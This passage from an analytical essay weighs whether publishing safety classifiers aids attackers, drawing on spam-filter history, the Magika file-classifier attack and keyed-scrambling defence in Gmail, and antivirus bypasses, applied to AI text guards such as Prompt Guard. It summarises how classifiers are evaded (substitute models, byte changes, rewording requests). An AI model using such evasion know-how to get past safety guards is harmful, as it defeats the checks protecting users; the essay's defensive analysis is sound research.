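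The largest spam operations then adopted the practice. In October 2007 a burst of spam promoted Ron Paul, a candidate for US president. *Inside the "Ron Paul" Spam Botnet* (Stewart, 2007) traced it to Reactor Mailer, a service that sent mail through infected computers and let customers check a message's SpamAssassin score before sending it. The customer behind the Ron Paul mailing used about 3,000 infected computers and a list of 162 million addresses. At its peak Reactor Mailer sent an estimated 60% of the world's spam, according to *The Rise and Fall of Reactor Mailer* (Stern, 2009).

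A rival service, Cutwail, did the same. Stone-Gross, Holz and colleagues gained access to 16 of its servers in 2010 and reported in *The Underground Economy of Spam* (2011) that each control server ran its own copy of SpamAssassin. It automatically scored every new message template so that the customer could adjust the template until it passed. In these cases, real attackers used a published filter on a very large scale. They used it as a private scorer, with no sign of anything as elaborate as a gradient attack.

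How much it helped them is less clear. Skoll (2005), who sold anti-spam software, replied to Smith that a built-in copy didn't "help spammers all that much" because it could evaluate only the fixed rules and couldn't reliably reproduce the blacklist checks or a site's trained statistical filter. Cutwail's records support the point about blacklists. About 75% of its infected computers were on at least one blacklist within six hours of coming online, and 90% within about 18 hours, regardless of how their messages scored.

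Receiving servers accepted 30.3% of the messages that Cutwail tried to send. Invalid addresses caused 53.3% of the errors and blacklisting 16.9%, while only 3.5% of servers reported flagging the content as spam. The low rate might mean that testing against SpamAssassin worked, but it might equally mean that most filters moved the message to a junk folder without telling the sender. Nobody seems to have compared tested and untested messages, which would have shown whether testing helped.

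Spammers could buy addresses at free services such as Gmail, Hotmail and Yahoo for roughly half the usual price. Stone-Gross and colleagues thought this was probably because those companies had better filters. Spammers also couldn't install those filters on their own servers, which hints that keeping filters closed helps. But a company that handles mail for millions of people can spot a mass mailing much faster than a small site can, so secrecy may have accounted for little of the discount.

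Public rules still made spammers work harder. Slides published by SpamAssassin (2004) quote a spammer complaining that the standard settings of one mailing program now got very high spam scores, and that sending spam had become "more of an art".

### Attacks on statistical filters

Meanwhile, researchers were studying filters that learn from examples, which more closely resemble today's safety classifiers. They concentrated on attacks that pad spam with harmless words. The results depended heavily on what the attacker could learn about the filter. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) describes a test in which only 0.04% of messages padded with random words got through. When the attacker could tell which messages had arrived, 10,000 messages to one user were enough to find words that got spam past the filter. Blocking remote images in email prevented this attack by removing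 the feedback.

Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), put numbers on the value of access. They trained two common types of filter on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled, and set each to block 10% of legitimate mail. They then estimated how many added words would get half of the blocked spam through:

| Attacker's access | Words needed, naive Bayes filter | Words needed, maximum entropy filter |
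|---|---|---|
| None (educated guesses from four word lists) | 112 to 257 | 149 to 735 |
| A few thousand test messages | 59 | 20 |
| 60,000 to 70,000 test messages | 29 | 9 |

An attacker with either filter's weights could have read off the most useful words and so matched or beaten the bottom row without sending any test messages, saving up to about 69,000. The attacker would also have known which guessed word list to use, since the list that worked best against one filter worked worst against the other.

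Lowd and Meek point out that reducing the number of test messages an attacker needs matters more for some targets than others. A spammer who wants to get 10 million emails past a filter can easily send 100,000 test messages, but if the filter guards only 1,000 accounts, even 10,000 may be too many. Publication therefore removes an obstacle that mainly protects small deployments, which are also the most likely to run a downloaded filter unchanged.

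Wittel and Wu, in *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters* (2004), thought that the range of filters in use made a strong general attack difficult to develop. Spammers also didn't always use the attacks that researchers demonstrated. After a 2008 paper showed how to corrupt the training of SpamBayes, an open-source filter, Mason remarked in *interesting paper* (2008) that the attack resembled one from 2004 that Mason hadn't seen spammers use.

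### Updates as a defence

Frequent retraining was the only remedy Lowd and Meek found that worked. Their attacks cut the amount of spam blocked by 63% to 99.9%. After they retrained the filters on 5,000 messages that included altered spam, the filters blocked almost exactly as much spam as before the attack, and sometimes slightly more. But the attacker in this experiment didn't respond to the retraining. Lowd and Meek write that they "assume (and hope!)" a filter can retrain faster than spammers can find new words.

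Spammers evidently saw fast filter updates as a threat. The manual for the Cutwail botnet advised customers to keep each mailing short so that filters had less time to update. *The Tricks of the Trade* (Iedemska, Stringhini and colleagues, 2014) translates the manual from Russian and reports that much of the manual's mathematics is wrong. The advice is therefore better evidence of what the botnet's makers believed than of what worked.

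SpamAssassin's developers built a system for distributing new rules between releases. SpamAssassin's *The "sought" ruleset* describes a script that wrote rules automatically from mail sent to decoy addresses and published a new set every four hours. Wilton's figure allows a rough estimate of the benefit of updating that often. If a rule's strength decays exponentially and falls by 80% in 16 hours, it halves about every 7 hours. Rules replaced every 4 hours would then average about 82% of full strength, rules replaced daily about 38%, and rules replaced weekly about 6%. The calculation assumes that every new rule is as good as the last and that every site installs it at once. The four-hour rules also needed someone to maintain them, and the project has since retired them.

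### How far the comparison carries

A published safety classifier has no comparable supply of new rules. Its weights stay the same until the developer releases a new version, and Meta took about nine months to replace the first Prompt Guard after outsiders reported the flaw. SpamAssassin's record therefore supports publishing a filter that somebody keeps updating much more than it supports publishing one and leaving it unchanged, which is closer to what happened to the copies of Prompt Guard that people still download.

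Spammers also needed volume, and many people attacking an AI system do not. Spam services charged about $100 to $500 per million emails. If a filter stops 90% of messages, the spammer pays ten times as much for each one delivered and may go out of business. Someone who wants one set of dangerous instructions needs about ten tries to get past a classifier that stops 90% of independent attempts.

Defenders also learned from the volume of spam. Spammers could test a message privately against SpamAssassin, but they then had to send it to millions of addresses, some of which were decoys. A rule written four hours later still protected everyone whose copy hadn't yet arrived. By contrast, someone who prepares an attack on a private copy of a safety classifier may send the live system only a handful of requests, and improving the filter the next day doesn't undo an answer the attacker already has.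 If the attacker posts the method online, though, the provider can see a pattern in the requests of the many people who copy it.

Attackers' slow tools protect AI systems less than they protected mailboxes. A spammer with an old mailing program might need months to change how its messages looked, while someone with a new jailbreak only has to paste it. SpamAssassin's blacklists also checked the sender's identity, which spammers could not change by testing messages against the published rules. A company that relies on a published classifier alone, without account limits or logs, lacks this kind of defence.

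The comparison with spam is closest where abusers of an AI system or website also need to act in bulk. Wikimedia tested gpt-oss-safeguard partly to filter spam, and people who post fake reviews must post many of them to make money. A review site can also change its written policy for gpt-oss-safeguard every day, much as SpamAssassin's developers changed their rules, but a new policy won't fix a mistake that the model makes however the policy is worded.

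## Malware filtering with a published model

In February 2024 Google published a file classifier called Magika while running the same weights in Gmail, which McKenzie and colleagues advise developers of text guards not to do. Magika identifies a file's type, such as a PDF or a Windows program, from its contents. According to the blog post announcing the release, *Magika* (2024), Google uses the classifier to send files from Gmail, Google Drive and Safe Browsing to suitable security scanners. Google said it published the model to help other software identify files more accurately and to give researchers a reliable tool.

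Magika identifies a file's type, not whether the file is malicious. Gmail first checks each attachment for signs of known malware, then uses Magika to choose a scanner for that type of file. Running every specialised scanner on every attachment would take too much time and computing power. If Magika mistakes a malicious PDF for a music file, the PDF scanner may never check it. Anthropic's lightweight first-stage classifier has a similar role.

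Magika's weights take up about 1 megabyte, and the model reads only 1,536 bytes of each file, whatever its size. In *Magika*, Fratantonio, Invernizzi and colleagues (2024) reported an average F1 score of 99% across 113 file types. They estimated that each day Magika sends scanners for Microsoft Office documents several million files that would otherwise have gone unscanned. Gmail may therefore be safer with Magika than without it, even though attackers can sometimes fool the classifier.

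The developers knew about the risk of evasion. In July 2024 the user lebr0nli (2024) reported on the project's public issue tracker that Magika had identified a working program, with complete confidence, as a different type of file. The developers replied that a newer version already classified the program correctly, but that making Magika fully resistant to such attacks was "likely an impossible task". Fratantonio and colleagues also warned in their paper that attackers could use the open model to find small changes that fool it, and that defending against them would take significant work.

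### Attacking the copy inside Gmail

*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) describes a much more thorough attack, which the researchers disclosed while Gmail was still running the published weights. Milad Nasr also led the study of twelve published defences. Seven of the paper's ten authors had worked on Magika itself, so this was largely Google testing its own product. The researchers guessed that Gmail ran the published weights and confirmed it by sending several files through Gmail and comparing its behaviour with the public model's, which an outsider could also have done.

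The researchers tested 1,130 files, ten of each of Magika's 113 types, and used gradients computed from the weights to choose which bytes to change. At first they ignored whether an altered file would still open. Changing fewer than three bytes made Magika misclassify over half of the files, and changing five raised that to 90%. Five bytes is a tiny part of most files, but it is about 0.3% of the part Magika reads.

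The researchers then allowed only changes that kept the file format intact, testing seven formats often used to send malware, including PDF, ZIP and Word documents. The attack succeeded 90% of the time with 13 changed bytes, and every time when they set no limit.

Most of the 1,130 files were probably harmless, because Magika's developers had excluded any VirusTotal file that an antivirus program flagged. This matters little for Magika, which identifies only a file's type, but the tests therefore measured how often files would go to the wrong scanner, not how often malware would get through. The researchers confirmed that malicious files still worked only in the case of those used in their Gmail demonstration.

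For that demonstration, they got permission from the Gmail team and sent an altered malicious PDF from one account to another that they controlled. Gmail delivered it. The result is only a proof of concept, for several reasons:

- They report a single file, so there is no success rate.
- They chose a PDF that popular antivirus programs already missed, to avoid Gmail's check for known malware.
- Gmail has other checks besides Magika, and the researchers had to alter the file further to get past them. Those alterations could stop a recipient's computer from opening the file normally, although it did open on Ubuntu 22, a version of the Linux operating system.
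- They don't report what happened to a copy with every alteration except the ones aimed at Magika, which would have shown how much the classifier contributed.

The study also doesn't include a query-only attack on the original Gmail model, so it doesn't directly measure how much extra help the published weights give attackers. Nasr and colleagues call Magika an exception to the claim that real attackers don't compute gradients, because fooling it is easier than writing malware that a specialised scanner can't recognise. But they acknowledge that an attacker could change bytes at random and keep whatever worked. More than half of the files needed fewer than three changes, so random search on a private copy would probably have worked well too.

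### Giving Gmail a different model

Attackers would still have had Magika's weights if Google had stopped publishing the model, so the researchers looked for ways to make Gmail's private model different enough that attacks developed on the public one would no longer transfer. They assumed that an attacker knew Magika's design and training method and could collect similar files and train substitute models. They tested every defence on the same 1,130 files.

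The simplest defence was to retrain Magika from a different random starting point and keep the new copy private. With ten bytes changed, attacks built on one such copy succeeded against a second copy 35% of the time. Nasr and colleagues compare this with 90% for an attacker who has the exact weights, but that attacker needed to change only five bytes, so the drop at an equal number of bytes was somewhat larger.

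Nasr and colleagues recovered most of this loss by training several substitutes and looking for changes that fooled all of them at once. Even one extra substitute helped a lot, and with more, the attack did almost as well as a direct attack on the target. Training takes little compute by the standards of AI. Fratantonio and colleagues trained the original Magika on one consumer graphics card in 6 days and 21 hours, using files from GitHub and VirusTotal.

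Once Gmail no longer runs the published weights, they give an attacker one more substitute model, which saves roughly a week of computing on one graphics card and the work of collecting millions of files. Google's published design and training method probably help more, because they let an attacker train as many substitutes as the budget allows. Keeping the weights private but publishing everything else would therefore not have slowed this attacker much.

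Changing the private model's architecture (the number and size of its layers) reduced transfer further. Success rose again when the attacker trained substitutes with many different architectures. Nasr and colleagues note that even this can't guarantee success against a defender with a lot of computing power.

They also tried hiding which parts of a file the private model reads. This made transfer much harder for an attacker with a single substitute, but an attacker with up to 4,096 substitutes, each reading different parts, succeeded more than 90% of the time. An attacker who also sent test files to the live system could work out roughly which parts it read, and then needed fewer substitutes.

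Adversarial training, which adds altered files with their correct labels to the training data, is the best-known defence against this kind of attack. It worked up to the number of changed bytes that the researchers had trained for, but beyond that the attack succeeded almost every time. It also lowered Magika's accuracy on ordinary files from 99% to 97% when they trained against ten changed bytes, and to below 90% when they trained against fifteen. Google's systems handle hundreds of billions of files a week, and a drop from 99% to 97% would mean 2 billion more mistakes for every 100 billion files. The true number could be quite different, because the test set had equal numbers of every file type and Gmail's users mostly send a few common ones.

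The last of the existing defences, from earlier work by Hong, Carlini and Kurakin, changed the public model instead of the private one. The developer trains the public model further until its gradients differ from the private model's, which misleads an attacker who follows them. This made the attack less effective and left the public model about as accurate as before. Again, an attacker who knew about the method regained most of the success by training more models in the same way. Even so, a company like OpenAI, which had a private model in service before it published a related one, could try this defence without changing the private model.

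### Scrambling the input with a secret key

The researchers then designed their own defence. Before the private model reads a file, the system splits the 1,536 bytes into 96 blocks of 16 and scrambles each block with a secret key, using part of AES, the standard cipher for encrypting data. The researchers train the private model on files scrambled with the same key, so it learns what each file type looks like after scrambling.

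AES normally repeats its scrambling step ten times or more, so that changing a single bit of a block changes the whole result unpredictably. Nearly identical files would then look unrelated, and the classifier could learn nothing useful. Nasr and colleagues found that accuracy dropped significantly as they added steps, so they used only one. One step adds less than a microsecond per file.

In a test of the defence, the attacker had 512 substitute models, each trained with a different key and starting point, and looked for changes that fooled all of them. Even with 50 changed bytes, the attack worked on the private model only 20% of the time. Some of those successes may not have transferred from the substitutes, because changing so many bytes can cause the private model to make ordinary mistakes.

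Training 512 models the way the original was trained would take one graphics card about 9.6 years, or roughly $42,000 at an assumed rental price of 50 cents an hour. An attacker could probably do it for less, since Fratantonio and colleagues found that Magika became very accurate within the first few of its 30 passes through the training data. If three passes were enough, the price would fall to about $4,200. A criminal group could afford either sum, but spending it would help little against this defence.

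Google engineers put the keyed classifier into Gmail, and Nasr and colleagues say that none of the attacks they describe still works there. They conclude that the public version gives an attacker no advantage against a private model with a defence like theirs. If they are right, the private model has changed enough that attackers can learn little about it from the public one.

However, the researchers admit that the number of changed bytes is a poor measure of an attacker's effort. Nobody checks the bytes of an attachment for anything odd, and many common file formats have room for far more than 50 changes. The keyed classifier still fails when an attacker changes many bytes, even at random. The defence may therefore make precise attacks harder without preventing crude ones.

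Attackers can also still test files on the live system, since anyone can open a Gmail account, send files to it and see which ones arrive. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that a large enough search of this kind could get past the key. In an appendix, they say an attacker who can attack the target directly does better than one who relies on substitutes. But Google can see these attempts, and the sender learns only what happened to the attachment, not how Magika classified it.

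### How good a key it is

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) apply Kerckhoffs's principle to machine learning in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. They say a defender's secret should be easy to replace and should reveal nothing to someone who queries the system. Carlini also co-wrote the Magika study.

Replacing the keyed classifier works fairly well. Google can generate a new AES key instantly, but must then train a new model on files scrambled with that key. This takes up to a week on one card, and presumably much less on Google's own machines. More importantly, attacks that fool the old model should rarely fool the new one. The experiment with 512 substitutes tested almost exactly this, and attacks that fooled 512 models with other keys rarely fooled the model with Gmail's key. Ordinary retraining doesn't give the same protection, as the 35% transfer rate shows.

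Nasr and colleagues don't report trying to learn the key by querying Gmail, so it is unknown whether attackers could. The defence relies on attackers never seeing the scrambled files, because a codebreaker who could see files before and after a single step of AES would find the key easily.

Under a strict application of Kerckhoffs's principle, the attacker would also have the private model's weights and lack only the key. The researchers didn't test this case. Their attacker had neither the weights nor the key, and they say that one with full access to the system could still succeed. Gmail therefore still has to protect the private weights, as well as a key that it can replace.

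Researchers had been trying keyed classifiers on images for several years. *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks* (2018) assumed that attackers know everything except the key, and described a scenario in which every self-driving car has its own. *Sitatapatra* (2019) built keys into the network itself. An attacker who could see the network's inputs and outputs could still fool it, but the same attacks no longer worked on a network with a different key.

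Individual keys would also make it harder for an attacker to reuse one search against many companies. But earlier keyed defences have not always worked. *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2020) claimed that attackers couldn't extract the key from the trained model. *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Multiple Encrypted Patch Embeddings* (2023) noted that researchers had found key-based image defences still vulnerable to attackers who adapted to them. Gmail's version is new, and so far mainly its designers have tested it.

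### Why the key may not work for language

Nasr and colleagues aren't sure their defence would work on other tasks. They suspect it works for Magika because file types differ so much that a classifier can still tell them apart after scrambling. On harder tasks with subtler patterns, they think the defence could make the classifier much less accurate.

With a fixed key, the same 16 bytes always produce the same scrambled block. Many file types begin with nearly the same bytes, so their first scrambled blocks look alike, and the classifier can learn to recognise them. Words are harder to recognise because they don't stay in fixed places. The word "weapon" could start at any of 16 positions in a block, and its scrambled form would depend on that position and the letters around it. A classifier would have to learn all of these forms and how their meaning changes with the rest of the sentence.

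Scrambling would also deprive text guards of most of the benefit of pretraining. Llama Guard can judge a request because Meta built it from a Llama model that had already learned from an enormous amount of ordinary text, and that learning would be nearly useless on scrambled input. A developer would have to train a new language model on scrambled text for every new key. For a model with billions of weights, that would take vastly more computing than a week on one graphics card.

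A milder kind of scrambling might keep more of the meaning. *Protecting Privacy in Classifiers by Token Manipulation* (2024) tested one for a different purpose, to hide users' text from eavesdroppers on its way to a classifier. The method sorts the vocabulary into pairs or triples of tokens and replaces every token with one representative of its group. An eavesdropper can't be sure of the original text but can make statistical guesses, for example by assuming that it was grammatical English. A classifier relies on the same regularities in language, so if it still works on the scrambled text, an attacker may be able to work around the scrambling too.

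A key would also do nothing to stop a guard from misjudging what a request means. If a guard passes a harmful request because it is presented as business research, as in many of Young's new prompts, a guard trained on scrambled text will probably make the same mistake. Magika's weakness was that small, meaningless changes could alter its output, and the key makes those changes harder to find. Some attacks on text guards use similar changes, such as the odd strings of tokens that gradient methods produce, but an attacker who can't use them can still reword the request.

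### Whether publishing Magika was worth it

Nasr and colleagues concede that open-sourcing Magika may have made attacks easier, but they say it also lets security researchers study a real system and develop better defences. They hope their work will encourage more publication. They released the defence code alongside Magika and withheld the attack code, though universities can ask for it.

Their study is weaker evidence for publishing the model than lebr0nli's report, because researchers at Google could have tested Gmail's classifier even if the company had never released it. lebr0nli was outside the company and had used Magika's weakness in a hacking competition. However, the report gave only one example, which the next version happened to fix.

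There is no good evidence that publication caused harm either. Fratantonio and colleagues reported no significant concerns after Magika had run in Gmail for more than six months. But Google might never have noticed a malicious attachment that Gmail misidentified as something harmless.

Google kept publishing Magika after the attack became known. *Announcing Magika 1.0* (6 November 2025) introduced a version that recognises more than 200 file types and reported over a million downloads a month. Gmail now uses a different model, so Google has moved to the third view, publishing a general classifier and keeping the deployed one private.

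Other organisations that use Magika to route suspicious files don't get Gmail's key. Google's project page for *Magika* lists VirusTotal and the malware-tracking service abuse.ch among its users, though it doesn't say which version they run. An organisation that wants the same protection could use the released code to train a private version with its own key, but it would have to collect its own training files because Google can't share the ones it used. Most people who download a free tool to identify files are unlikely to do this, and many of them don't face attackers.

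### Security software on customers' computers

Antivirus software usually runs on the customer's own computer, unlike Gmail's classifier, so outsiders can reverse-engineer it as they did NeuralHash. Cylance, an antivirus company then owned by BlackBerry, did not publish its machine-learning model, but in July 2019 the Australian security firm Skylight Cyber published a way to bypass it.

According to Skylight's account, quoted in the AI Incident Database (a public catalogue of AI failures), the researchers studied the product's engine and model and found a bias that let them disguise malicious files with one simple change. The change worked on all ten of the most common malicious programs of May 2019 and on nearly 90% of a larger set of 384.

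CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates reports of software vulnerabilities, put the reported success rate at about 85% and noted that Cylance's own tests found 50%. It judged that at either rate the method would take attackers little effort, and that unsophisticated attackers could use it on any program they had. Cylance disputed Skylight's description of the method as a "universal bypass", according to SC Media. Loeb (2019) pointed out in *Skylight Says Cylance Can Be Bypassed; Cylance Says, 'Not So Fast, There!'* that Skylight hadn't told Cylance before publishing, so Cylance had no chance to prepare a fix.

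Skylight had to do some extra work because Cylance hadn't published its model's weights, but the outcome was similar to what happened to Prompt Guard, whose weights were public.

Elastic, another company that sells security software, instead published the rules its product uses. It opened its rules for analysing security logs in 2020, and later announced in *Continued leadership in open and transparent security* that it was also publishing all the rules and signatures that block malware on customers' computers. Its main reason was that customers can't judge how well a product protects them, or fill its gaps, if they can't see how it works.

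In response to the objection that publication helps attackers, the company also argued that attackers will get the rules anyway, by extracting them from an installed copy or by trial and error. It therefore tries to write rules for techniques that attackers can't easily do without, and adds other layers of defense in case one fails. It expected some critics to use the published rules to embarrass it and some competitors to copy them, but decided that the benefits to customers mattered more.

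Elastic still maintains its detection rules in public, but its announcement gave no figures on whether attackers have bypassed the product more often since. The decision also covered human-readable rules and signatures, not neural network weights. A customer who reads a rule can see what it misses and write another, but nobody can do that by reading a text guard's weights.

Elastic's approach works best when an attacker has to do something that the defender can recognise. For example, a rule that watches for ransomware encrypting a victim's files remains useful after attackers have read it, because the attack depends on that encryption. Magika had no such protection, because its attackers changed only bytes that the malware didn't need.
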